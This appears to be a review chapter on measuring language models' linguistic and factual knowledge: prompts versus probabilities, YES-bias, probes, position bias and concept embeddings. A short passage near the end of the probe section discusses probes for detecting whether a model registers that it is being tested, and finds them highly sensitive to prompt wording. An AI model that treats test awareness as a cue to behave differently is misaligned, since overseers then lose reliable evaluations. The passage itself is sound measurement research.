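Both methods gave high accuracy. Reading probabilities worked better for models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, but asking the model worked better for larger ones, so Hu and Levy's ranking of the two methods did not hold for those.

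The two methods still agreed poorly about individual pairs. Song and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The average kappa was about 0.25, so the two methods mostly fail on different sentence pairs. If each method were right on 90% of the pairs, for example, they would agree on 82% if their errors were unrelated, and on 86.5% with a kappa of 0.25.

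Song and colleagues then tested for introspection, by which they mean that a model's answers reveal something about its own probabilities that a similar model's answers would not. Some of their OLMo 2 models differed only in the random numbers that started their training. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of an otherwise identical model, but they did not. Models that were more alike predicted each other better, but being the same model did not help further. A second experiment, on predicting words, gave the same result, even on nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where no correct answer could guide both the model's answers and its probabilities.

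*Looking Inward* (2024) had reached a more favorable conclusion. It reported that models trained to predict their own behavior did so better than other models trained on records of that behavior. This advantage disappeared for some properties of longer responses, and a model was no better than others at predicting whether hints would sway it. Song and colleagues object that the comparison didn't control for how similar the models were, and that the result leaves open whether models can introspect without special training. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains why the comparison with other models matters. People know that they are hungry without observing their own behavior. If another model can infer the same fact from the same text, a model's correct self-report is no evidence that it has this kind of direct access to its own states. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models*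 (2026), the overall evidence is mixed.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that their result is negative and that larger closed models might behave differently. Nobody can run their test on a closed model that doesn't return sentence probabilities. Until someone can, a closed model's statement about which word it would write next should carry little more weight than a similar model's guess.

### Models of 2026

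In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) found that asking a model can now work much better than reading its probabilities. He tested 17 open models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families on 282 sentence pairs that differ only in emphasis. For example, in reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is natural and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd.

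Sentence probabilities did better than chance in every model and better than prompts in the small models. But the three best results came from forced choices in larger models, the highest being 95.3% for Gemma 4 31B. Yes/no questions about single sentences generally did worse than forced choices.

Pasternak suggests that models rarely write emphasized words unprompted, which lowers the probability of both sentences and makes the difference between them noisier. In a forced choice, the model only has to read the emphasis. To test this, he replaced capitals and boldface with random symbols, as in "$:#book#:$", which a model would be even less likely to write. Accuracy fell for both methods, but more for probabilities. Forced choices significantly outperformed probabilities in 12 of the 34 combinations of model and prompt, up from 5 with ordinary emphasis. He compares probabilities to language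 production in people and forced choices to comprehension. On that view, the two measures could both be valid and still disagree.

In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) asked three closed models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna) to choose between the two sentences in each of 348 BLiMP pairs. About 20 people had also judged each pair. The models agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of the pairs, slightly more often than panels of five people did (93.4%).

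Nineteen of the pairs had a questionable answer key, because at most half the people chose the sentence that BLiMP's creators intended. The models went against the key on only 9% to 20% of these, compared with 47% for a single person. On "James is pleasant to flee from" and "James is apt to flee from", people split evenly, while all three models chose the first, as intended. The models' apparent mastery may reflect better knowledge of textbook grammar than of ordinary usage, and they may also have seen BLiMP, which has been public since 2020. On a newer collection in Quebec French, the models agreed with the majority less often than five-person panels did, and they went against the key on 38% to 46% of the questionable pairs.

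Tang and Qu also measured sentence probabilities in ten small open models. The models did 18.9 points worse on pairs that Gemini's ratings had called into question than on the others, although most people agreed with the answer key in both groups. So the closed model's judgments and the open models' probabilities tend to fail on the same sentences. Some of this overlap is due to ordinary difficulty, since the open models also did 13.7 points worse on pairs that a single person got "wrong".

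### What else goes into a sentence's probability

Hu and Levy treat a model's probabilities as the standard for checking its answers. This is correct by definition for word prediction, because the probability is the model's prediction, but it is only an assumption for grammar. A sentence can be improbable because it is long, contains rare words or says something strange.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues explain why minimal pairs get around much of this. They treat a sentence as the expression of a message m, with a small probability ε that the speaker makes an error. Under their assumptions,

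log P(good sentence) ≈ log P(m)

log P(bad sentence) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + c

where c is roughly constant. Subtracting one from the other removes the message and leaves the cost of the error. If the messages differ, the subtraction fails. "He went to the store herself" may be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store herself", simply because people write "he" much more often than "Cordelia".

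The theory also predicts that probabilities will be worse at sorting unpaired sentences. GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B got about 80% of minimal pairs right. When Hu and colleagues pooled the sentences, the AUC never exceeded 0.75, even after corrections for length and word frequency. One of the better corrections subtracts each word's general frequency and averages over the N words:

score = (1/N) · Σ_t [log p(w_t | preceding words) − log p(w_t)]

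Critics led by Evelina Leivada object that people can judge a sentence without seeing a matching one, so a measure that needs pairs gives models an unfair advantage. Hu and colleagues answer that a fair test has to suit the system it examines. That is a reasonable defense of using pairs to find out what a model has learned, but it doesn't make probability a good test of whether a single sentence is acceptable.

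Word frequency affects comparisons within pairs less than one might expect. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) rebuilt BLiMP with common, rare and very rare words. Sentences with rarer words became much less probable, but the accuracy of seven base models fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points between the common and the very rare words. Asking yes/no questions does not avoid the problem, since the median drop was 4.0 points for syntax, compared with 2.7 for sentence probabilities.

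Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, also makes probabilities harder to interpret. An assistant's probabilities describe what it would write in a reply, which its developers have deliberately changed. Even a base model's probabilities may not capture everything it has learned about grammar. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) suggests that hidden states may encode grammaticality separately from the probability of a string.

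In a preliminary test by Hu and Levy in Mandarin, text-davinci-003 gave the better sentence a higher probability 60% of the time, but picked it 80% of the time when asked. If they had tested only that model in that language, they might have concluded that prompting reveals knowledge that can't be seen in the probabilities.

### Choosing a measure

Sentence probabilities suit research on what a model has picked up from its training text, such as whether it has learned subject-verb agreement and how early in training. The paired sentences being compared should match closely in meaning, and a base model is preferable. For small models, probabilities are often the only measure that works.

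Asking a model suits research on what it does for the people who use it. A school that wants a model to correct essays needs to know how often its corrections are right, and a preference that shows up in the model's probabilities but not in its answers doesn't help the students. Asking is also the natural choice for judging single sentences, and for questions that can't be answered from probabilities, such as which of two sentences is more plausible but less well formed.

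Researchers can rarely choose between asking a closed model about language and reading its probabilities. If an interface returns token probabilities at all, it usually does so only for text the model writes, not for sentences the researcher supplies. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped letting users look up the probabilities of arbitrary tokens in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

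A researcher who gets a poor score from a closed model can look for the cause. Showing both sentences together, in both orders, makes the task easier without revealing any grammar. If the score rises, the first prompt understated the model's ability. The researcher can also give the original prompt to an open model and compare its answers with the probabilities it assigns to the sentences. If the open model assigns higher probabilities to the right sentences but gives the wrong answers, the closed model's low score may have the same cause.

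## A model that always answers yes

A poor score can hide knowledge that shows up in a model's probabilities. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) give an extreme example in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They put 1,200 logic questions to Qwen3-0.6B, an open model. The right answer was NO for half of them, but the model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. Its answer margins still separated valid conclusions from invalid ones fairly well.

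### Premises, conclusions and foils

The questions came from 600 short proofs, which used 30 logical structures in 20 subject areas. Each question listed some premises, gave a candidate conclusion, and asked whether it followed. Every valid conclusion was paired with an invalid one, called a foil, that differed from it by a single change of meaning. Most foils added or removed a "not", but some only rearranged the words. For example, one valid conclusion was that an application builds and a module gets marked as tested, and its foil swapped the application and the module.

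The model also answered YES to 503 more foils that the researchers generated by fixed rules. Listing the two options in the opposite order did not change the result.

The answer margin (YES minus NO) separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887, while an internal probe reached 0.964. Villuri and colleagues trained the probe on 29 of the 30 logical structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognizing a structure from its training data.

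Logic doesn't account for all of the 0.964 score. Without the premises, a probe still reached 0.817, because a negated sentence often sounds implausible by itself. Foils that kept the same words but swapped roles gave a cleaner test, and the probe reached 0.915 on them with the premises but only 0.592 without. The model does seem to check conclusions against premises, though less well than 0.964 suggests.

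### How useful margins produce useless answers

A model that must choose between YES and NO picks YES whenever the margin is above zero. Suppose, as an invented example, that six questions have these margins:

| Conclusion | Margins |
|---|---|
| Valid | 5.1, 4.2, 3.6 |
| Invalid | 3.9, 2.8, 2.1 |

All six margins are positive, so the model answers YES six times and is right three times. Even at the lowest margin, YES is about eight times as probable as NO (e^2.1 ≈ 8.2). Yet the valid conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine pairs of a valid and an invalid conclusion, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. If the model answered YES only when the margin was above 3.2, it would get five of the six right.

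Adding the same number to every margin doesn't change the AUC, which depends only on the order of the margins, but it can greatly change accuracy, which depends on which margins are above zero. Villuri and colleagues measure this shift as the mean margin divided by the standard deviation of the margins. For the real model, this was 4.6, so a question's margin would have to be 4.6 standard deviations below average before the model answered NO.

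They then varied the wording, the answer labels and the order of the options across five open models. In the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, such as YES and NO, accuracy fell steadily as the displacement grew (rank correlation −0.93), while the AUC varied much less. When a rewording changes a model's accuracy on such questions, it has probably shifted the margins relative to zero more than it has changed how well the model handles the logic.

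### Repairs, and larger models

The simplest fix is to move the threshold. Villuri and colleagues fitted the threshold on 29 structures and applied it to the thirtieth. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81.0%, with a threshold of about 2.93. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and didn't require labeled answers, though it did require knowing that half the conclusions were valid.

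Putting four worked examples in the prompt gave an accuracy of 81.9%. The displacement fell from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01, while the AUC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples therefore mainly stopped the model from favoring YES and did little to improve its logic. They also changed the ranking of questions by margin somewhat, with a rank correlation of 0.79 between the margins before and after. Letting the model write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than any threshold on the original margins could achieve.

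Larger models from the same family had a different problem:

| Measurement | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when only YES or NO is possible | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the answer margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the internal probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

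The 8B model gave neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 free answers, and it was right on 93.7% of the rest. Counting those 113 answers as wrong makes it look worse at logic than the 4B model. Anyone can find this failure to answer YES or NO from the text alone by counting unusable answers separately from wrong ones.

### Three failures that look alike

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers may be no better than chance:

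| Failure | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | High | High | A new threshold or worked examples |
| Verdict computed but not read out | Near 0.5 | High | Access to hidden states |
| No verdict found | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | None through the threshold or the probe |

Qwen3-0.6B's problem is mostly a misplaced threshold. The probe outperforms the margin by about 0.08, which suggests that a little of the information the model computes also fails to reach its output. For the 4B and 8B models, the difference is only about 0.01.

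A second task produced the third failure. An ant moves around a grid, and the model has to say whether a stated final position is correct. Each wrong position was the right answer to another question, so the position alone gave nothing away. With four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's 0.581. With two or three moves, they were 0.587 and 0.704, which suggests that the model had partly worked out the position. It answered YES to everything in both versions. The same string of YES answers thus accompanied a good verdict on the logic questions and almost none on the longer paths. (A linear probe can also miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form, so its failure doesn't prove that there is no verdict.)

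A margin can also rank the cases backward. When Villuri and colleagues had the 4B model answer "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" otherwise, its margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options. Changing the threshold can't fix this, but reversing every answer would.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found backward rankings with ordinary answer words. He asked open models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. In the base version of Apertus, an 8-billion-parameter model, probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly, but the model's preference for "True" over "False" ranked them mostly backward, with an AUC of about 0.27. Supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to imitate example dialogues, made the ranking essentially perfect. Before fine-tuning, a probe trained on statements without "not" also ranked the negated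 statements backward. The base model may therefore have ignored the "not" and responded to whether the city and country matched, but Laubrock did not check this for individual statements.

### What to try with text alone

If a closed model answers YES to all 1,200 questions, the first thing to try is adding four worked examples to the prompt, two of them with the answer NO. If accuracy jumps from 50% to 80%, a misplaced threshold for answering YES is a likely cause, since four examples are unlikely to teach a model logic. If accuracy stays at 50%, the cause is still unknown.

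Reversing the question can be informative even when it lowers the score. When Villuri and colleagues negated theirs, so that YES became the right answer for invalid conclusions, Qwen3-0.6B scored 38%. The model now answered NO 40 times, 32 of them for invalid conclusions. Those 32 answers were wrong, but a model that could not tell valid conclusions from invalid ones would produce such an uneven split less than once in a thousand tries. The NO answers are therefore evidence that the model could tell them apart, which the overall score did not show.

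Once a model gives both answers at least occasionally, signal detection theory offers a way to separate its ability from its bias. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, use two standard formulas. H is the share of valid cases that get a YES, F is the share of invalid cases that get one, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

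criterion: c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose a model answers YES to 97% of valid conclusions and 80% of invalid ones. Its accuracy is 58.5%. The z values are 1.88 and 0.84, so d′ is 1.04 and c is −1.36, a strong bias toward YES. If the usual assumption of two equally wide normal curves holds, the same model with a well-placed threshold would be correct about 70% of the time. If the model answers YES to everything, the z values are infinite and the method fails, so the researcher first has to find a wording that gets some NO answers.

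A model biased toward YES may accept conclusions too easily, or it may just favor the word. Dong and colleagues separated these by asking both whether an action, such as using a humidifier in a very dry room, was wise and whether it was a mistake. Let τ be the model's reluctance to endorse an action and b its preference for the word "No". In the first question, both reduce endorsements, so the measured reluctance is τ + b. In the second, "No" endorses the action, so the measured reluctance is τ − b. The average of the two measurements is τ, and half their difference is b.

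Of the 16 open models tested this way, four seemed reluctant almost entirely because they were biased toward answering "No". The other twelve remained reluctant after the correction. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) also found a bias toward "no" in English, German and Polish, whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. Always answering YES is thus specific to particular models and prompts, and a researcher can't assume the direction of the bias in advance.

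A confidence rating can replace the margin that a closed model doesn't provide. In pilot work, Laubrock had four closed models judge whether people or AI had written short German chat messages. None of the models labeled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI with any of five prompts. But Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings ranked the messages with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt. GPT-5.4's ratings had AUCs between 0.53 and 0.73. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini's ratings ranked the messages backward, with AUCs between 0.20 and 0.34.

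Repeated sampling is slower but needs no rating. At a margin of 2.93, near the middle of Qwen3-0.6B's range, NO has a probability of 1/(1 + e^2.93), or about 5%. In a few hundred samples per question at temperature 1, NO would appear more often for some conclusions than for others. But setting top_p to 0.9 would remove these NOs.

When Villuri and colleagues estimated the bias from questions about meaningless placeholders and used it to correct the margins, accuracy reached only 55.9%, because the estimate varied by two standard deviations from one placeholder to another. The model's bias toward YES depended on the question containing real premises and conclusions.

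### Facts a model ranks but does not state

For questions with open answers, there is no single threshold to move. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a question q and a scoring method S,

K = (number of pairs in which S scores the right answer higher) / (number of pairs)

where each pair has one right and one plausible wrong answer. The score can be external, using only the probabilities in the model's output, or internal, using its hidden states. If the best internal score gives a higher K than every external one, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

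Their example is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B gave the candidates these scores:

| Candidate | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" when asked | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
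| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of two right answers with each of four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of writing them puts the right answer first in three pairs, so K, the share of pairs ranked correctly, is 3/8. Asking the model whether each answer is true gives a K of 5/8, and using the probe gives 8/8.

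Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, using three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, had a language model mark them, and added the right answer if it was missing. On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than that of the best external score in relative terms, as a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 would be. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

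The practical gain was smaller. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe rated highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the right answer was always added to the candidates, accuracy reached 32.0%.

Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. That may be true of their logic questions, but a misplaced threshold cannot explain the gap Gekhman and colleagues found on factual questions. If a model is too biased toward "True" for every candidate, all the scores for a question rise, but their ranking can stay the same. The gap must therefore come from how well each method ranks the candidates. The comparable figure in the logic experiment is the probe's small lead over the margin.

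The two results can both be right because the tasks differ. A logic question contains all the information the model needs, while a question about a record label requires it to recall an obscure fact. Ye and colleagues also found their largest gap between probes and answers on rare facts. The choice of wrong answers matters too. Gekhman and colleagues sampled theirs from the model, which makes the test hard. It also puts scoring by the probability of writing an answer at a disadvantage, because the sampled errors are ones the model is likely to write. The probe was also trained on labeled answers to about 2,000 other questions on the same four topics, while the external scores had no such training.

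Asking a model whether each candidate answer is true always ranked the candidates better than using the probability that the model would write them. This may be the most useful finding for closed models. The method needs the probability of "True", which a researcher could estimate by sampling. Asking for a numerical confidence score instead did poorly in early tests, though not in Laubrock's pilot with Claude Opus.

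Reasoning also changes which facts a model can produce. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that reasoning makes a correct answer more likely to appear among many samples, even when the model would almost never produce that answer without reasoning. Writing down related facts helped the models recall the answer, but invented facts in the reasoning made a wrong answer more likely. A model that never gives the correct answer in 1,000 immediate attempts may therefore still give it when allowed to reason first.

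### Favorite letters and positions

On multiple-choice questions, models can also be biased toward or against each option. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved all the right answers in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, to the same letter. GPT-3.5 scored 67.2% with the original order, 74.2% when the answer was always C and 60.9% when it was always D. The open model llama-30B scored 68.2% when the answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. It beat GPT-3.5 when every answer was A, although it scored 14 points lower with the original order.

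A model that favors D may be biased toward the letter or toward the last place in the list. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues measured how much GPT-3.5's accuracy varied depending on which of the four options was correct. The standard deviation was 5.5 points. Shuffling the letters, so that B might label the first option, reduced it only to 5.1. Removing the letters and having the model write out its choice reduced it to 1.0, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. Letters therefore mattered more than positions for GPT-3.5, but some open models still had a strong position bias without letters. Telling GPT-3.5 that the options had been shuffled did not reduce its bias.

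Duarte and colleagues dealt with such biases by asking each question in all 24 possible orders. A cheaper version averages over only four orders, in which each option appears once under each letter. Zheng and colleagues found a method that is cheaper still, PriDe. They assume that the observed probability of a letter combines a bias toward the letter with a belief about the option next to it:

P_observed(letter) ∝ P_bias(letter) · P_belief(option)

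In an invented question with two options, a model gives A 80% when A is the right answer and 60% after the answers are swapped. The odds in favor of A are 4 and 1.5. Their geometric mean, √(4 × 1.5) ≈ 2.45, is the bias toward the letter A. Dividing the first odds by this bias leaves 1.63, which corresponds to a probability of about 62% for the right answer. PriDe estimates the bias this way on a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, and divides it out of the rest. For GPT-3.5, Zheng and colleagues approximated the probabilities by sampling 100 answers.

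Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test of moving the answers on newer models. The table gives the difference in percentage points between each model's best and worst letter, with its thinking mode off. The last two columns use a prompt that tells the model to think step by step:

| Model | English, direct | English, five examples | English, step by step | Chinese, step by step |
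|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias, but the trend is uneven. Qwen3-235B did worse than Qwen3-8B when both answered directly. Worked examples corrected the bias toward YES but made the smallest model's letter bias far worse, possibly because some letters were right more often than others in the examples. A closed model that looks reliable in English can still have a large bias in another language. Each non-English test used about 1,400 questions, so a difference of two points could be due to chance, but a difference of 20.8 points could not.

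The claim that thinking models are nearly immune to position bias rests on two DeepSeek models, one of which had little bias left to remove.

The bias is easy to spot when a test's right answers are spread evenly across the options. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a question-answering system that chose D for 22 of 50 questions and A for only 8. The developers asked each question three times with the options in different orders and took a majority vote. On a separate set of questions, accuracy rose from 85.4% to 90.2%, but only two answers changed. In Laubrock's study, which used two options, the base version of OLMo 2 labeled 89% of the chat messages as AI with one order of the options and none with the other.

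### Where internal probes mislead

Closed models don't expose the internals that probes need, but even a successful probe may be detecting something simpler than knowledge. Villuri and colleagues also had models write conclusions, and trained probes to predict which ones were correct. A classifier that used only ten features of the visible text, such as length and completeness, did just as well, with an AUC of 0.870 against 0.856 for the probes. When two stronger language models graded the conclusions more carefully, the classifier beat the probes by 12 to 13 points at 4B. The models that wrote the conclusions often failed by producing fragments, which are visible in the text. The YES/NO format avoids this problem because correct and incorrect answers look the same.

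A comparison between a probe and a prompt can also be unequal. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether four open models recognize what a user's request requires, such as a web search, a calculation or a booking. Probes got all the labels right for 92.5% to 94.8% of the requests. The same models, given four worked examples and asked for the labels, did so for only 54% to 69%. But the probes had learned from 1,600 labeled requests, and simple text classifiers trained on the same requests, with no access to the models, scored 83% to 86%. Much of the gap may therefore be due to the training examples. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts might narrow the gap, and that they did not test whether the models use the information when they choose a tool.

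Laubrock found the same with the chat messages, where a classifier based on word frequencies separated human from AI texts at least as well as the probes did. A probe trained on newspaper articles ranked the chat messages backward, because the features that indicated AI writing in the articles indicated human writing in the messages.

Probes, like answers, can depend on the experimenter's wording. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines probes meant to detect whether a model registers that it is being tested. Each probe is a direction in the space of hidden states, calculated as the difference between the average hidden state for prompts that announce a test and the average for prompts that describe ordinary use. Noël built 36 directions for each model by pairing each of six test wordings with each of six ordinary-use wordings, while keeping the tasks inside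 the prompts identical.

Two directions built from the same wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Directions built from different wordings had a similarity of only 0.37. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, larger models appeared more aware of being tested with some wordings and less aware with others. The choice of model accounted for 0.8% of the variation in the scores.

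Noël built his probes by subtracting averages, so the figures may differ for probes fitted to labeled answers, like those of Villuri and colleagues. He also calculated how reliably a score from his design would rank the models, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a single wording, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited extra test items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited extra wordings would raise it to 0.541.

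## Building a map of concepts from a model's choices

Researchers can map a closed model's concepts from its answers, without the access to hidden states that let Noël look for directions in open models. They ask the model thousands or millions of questions about which things are alike, and an algorithm then gives each thing a position that fits the answers. In the resulting map, called an embedding, "badger" should lie near "bear" and far from "hammer". Psychologists developed the method to study people, whose mental representations are also hidden.

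### From choices to positions

In the odd-one-out task, the model sees three things and picks the one least like the other two, which amounts to choosing the most similar pair. In the anchored version, it sees one thing and picks which of two others is more like it. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) points out that people use rating scales differently, which is one reason to prefer these tasks to numerical ratings.

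The third object provides a context for comparing the other two. In *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior*, Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) note that people might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if the third object is wine. Given a tomato, a lipstick and a rock, people could pair the tomato with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because people can throw both.

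Their method, sparse positive similarity embedding (SPoSE), gives each object a list of numbers, none of them negative. Each number describes how strongly some quality applies to the object. The similarity of objects i and j is the sum of the products of their numbers:

S_ij = Σ_f x_if · x_jf

When someone sees objects i, j and k, the probability of leaving out k is

P(k is the odd one out) = exp(S_ij) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)]

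This is the softmax function again, applied to three pairs of objects instead of a vocabulary of tokens. Here is an invented map of four objects:

| Object | Food | Vehicle | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Lemon | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fire engine | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Ambulance | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

The tomato and the lemon have a similarity of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The tomato and the fire engine share only their redness, so their similarity is 1, and the lemon and the fire engine have a similarity of 0. The fire engine is the odd one out with a probability of 71.8%, the lemon with 20.6% and the tomato with 7.6%. If an ambulance replaces the fire engine, the lemon's probability drops to 8.7%, because the tomato no longer shares its redness with another object.

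The algorithm works backwards from choices to numbers. It starts with random numbers, compares the predicted probabilities with the recorded choices, and adjusts the numbers until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. It would find the "red" column from the difference between 20.6% and 8.7%, which the other two columns can't explain. People name the columns afterwards by looking at which objects have the highest numbers in each.

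Many sets of numbers fit the same choices equally well. An extra column with the same number for every object, for example, would raise all the similarities by the same amount and change no prediction. SPoSE therefore adds a penalty and looks for the numbers that maximize

Σ log P(recorded choice) − λ · Σ x_if

The penalty, of strength λ, pushes numbers toward zero, so that each object keeps only the qualities needed to explain the choices. Zheng, Baker and colleagues started with 90 columns, or dimensions, and kept 49.

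This map, fitted to 1.45 million choices that people had made about photographs, predicted 63.7% of new choices. No method could have predicted more than about 67.3%, because people disagree about many triplets. The map was also useful for other tasks. A classifier using it picked an object's category from 23 options 84.6% of the time, and the map predicted fairly well how typical of its category people considered an object to be.

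### Millions of choices by ChatGPT and Gemini

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, applied SPoSE to two closed models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. They gave the models the same 4.7 million odd-one-out questions that earlier researchers had given to some 12,000 people. The questions covered 1,854 objects from THINGS, a database of everyday objects.

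The triplets used are only 0.44% of the 1.06 billion possible. They are enough because each choice constrains the positions of three objects, and each object appears in thousands of choices. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) estimates that anchored triplets need n · d · log₂ n choices, where n is the number of objects and d the number of dimensions. For 1,854 objects and 66 dimensions, this gives about 1.3 million.

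Gemini saw photographs, as the people had. ChatGPT-3.5 accepted only text, so it received the name of each object and a description from WordNet (an electronic dictionary), Google or Wikipedia. Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model, to match the 66 of the human map. They then measured how well each map predicted new choices by the model, or the people, it came from:

| Measurement | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
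|---|---|---|---|
| New choices predicted | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Estimated ceiling | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Share of the ceiling | 87.1% | 85.9% | 95.4% |
| Same, after subtracting chance | 74% | 74% | 91% |

Random guessing would score 33.3%, so the last row subtracts that from both the score and the ceiling. By this stricter measure, the models' maps miss about a quarter of the predictable part of the models' choices, while the human map misses less than a tenth.

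The ceilings come from 1,000 questions that Du and colleagues asked each model 14 to 25 times. These ceilings imply that ChatGPT-3.5 often changed its answer, which is strange at a temperature as low as 0.01. If the order of the three objects varied between repeats, a preference for certain positions could explain it.

Most of the dimensions were easy to name. Animals, food and technology appeared in all three maps. Of ChatGPT-3.5's 66 dimensions, 31 correlated above 0.4 with a dimension of the human map, as did 42 of Gemini's. Some of the models' categories, such as livestock, headwear and frozen treats, were narrower than people's.

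The human map had dimensions for white, red and black that the models' maps lacked. ChatGPT-3.5's map may have lacked them because its prompt used dictionary definitions, which seldom mention the color of the particular object in the photograph. Du and colleagues found that descriptions of the individual images made the model's choices more like people's. But Gemini received the photographs, and its map still had no dimension for a specific color.

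Du and colleagues also compared the maps with brain scans of people looking at natural scenes. They predicted where each scene would fall on a map's dimensions, calculated how similar each pair of scenes should be, and checked whether scenes predicted to be similar produced similar brain activity. ChatGPT-3.5's map did about 60% as well as the human map, and Gemini's about 85%. When they used the dimensions to predict activity at each point in the brain, ChatGPT-3.5's map did 90% as well as the human one, and Gemini's nearly matched it.

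The maps fit the brain data best in regions that respond selectively to faces, bodies or places. Any map that separates people and animals from buildings should fit those regions to some degree, so the data support the coarse layout of the maps more than their details.

### One model, several maps

All of Du and colleagues' choices came from a single task. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, had already tested whether different tasks give the same map. They used 30 concepts, half of them tools and half reptiles or amphibians, and three tasks:

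- **Feature lists.** Participants list features of each concept, such as "has claws", and raters then check every feature against every concept. Two concepts are similar if they share many features.
- **Anchored triplets.** Participants choose which of two words is closer in meaning to a third.
- **Pairwise ratings.** Participants rate the similarity of all 435 pairs on a scale from 1 to 7.

The human feature lists came from Dutch-speaking students in Belgium, and the other human answers came from Americans about a decade or more later. GPT-3 did all three tasks through OpenAI's interface. For the feature lists, it first described each concept five times, which yielded 580 features. It then answered 17,400 questions like "In one word, Yes/No: Are alligators ectothermic?"

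Suresh and colleagues turned the results of each task into a three-dimensional map. To compare two maps, they used a procedure that rotates and rescales one until it fits the other as closely as possible. The share of variance is then the part of the layout that the two have in common:

| Maps compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature lists and triplets | 96% | 72% |
| Feature lists and pairwise ratings | 84% | Under 50% |
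| Triplets and pairwise ratings | 72% | Under 50% |

How closely GPT-3's map matched the human map therefore depended on the task. When both were built from feature lists, the two maps shared 89% of their variance, compared with 80% for triplets and 51% for pairwise ratings. Researchers using a single task would have reported that GPT-3 organizes these concepts much as people do if they had chosen feature lists, but that it largely doesn't if they had chosen ratings.

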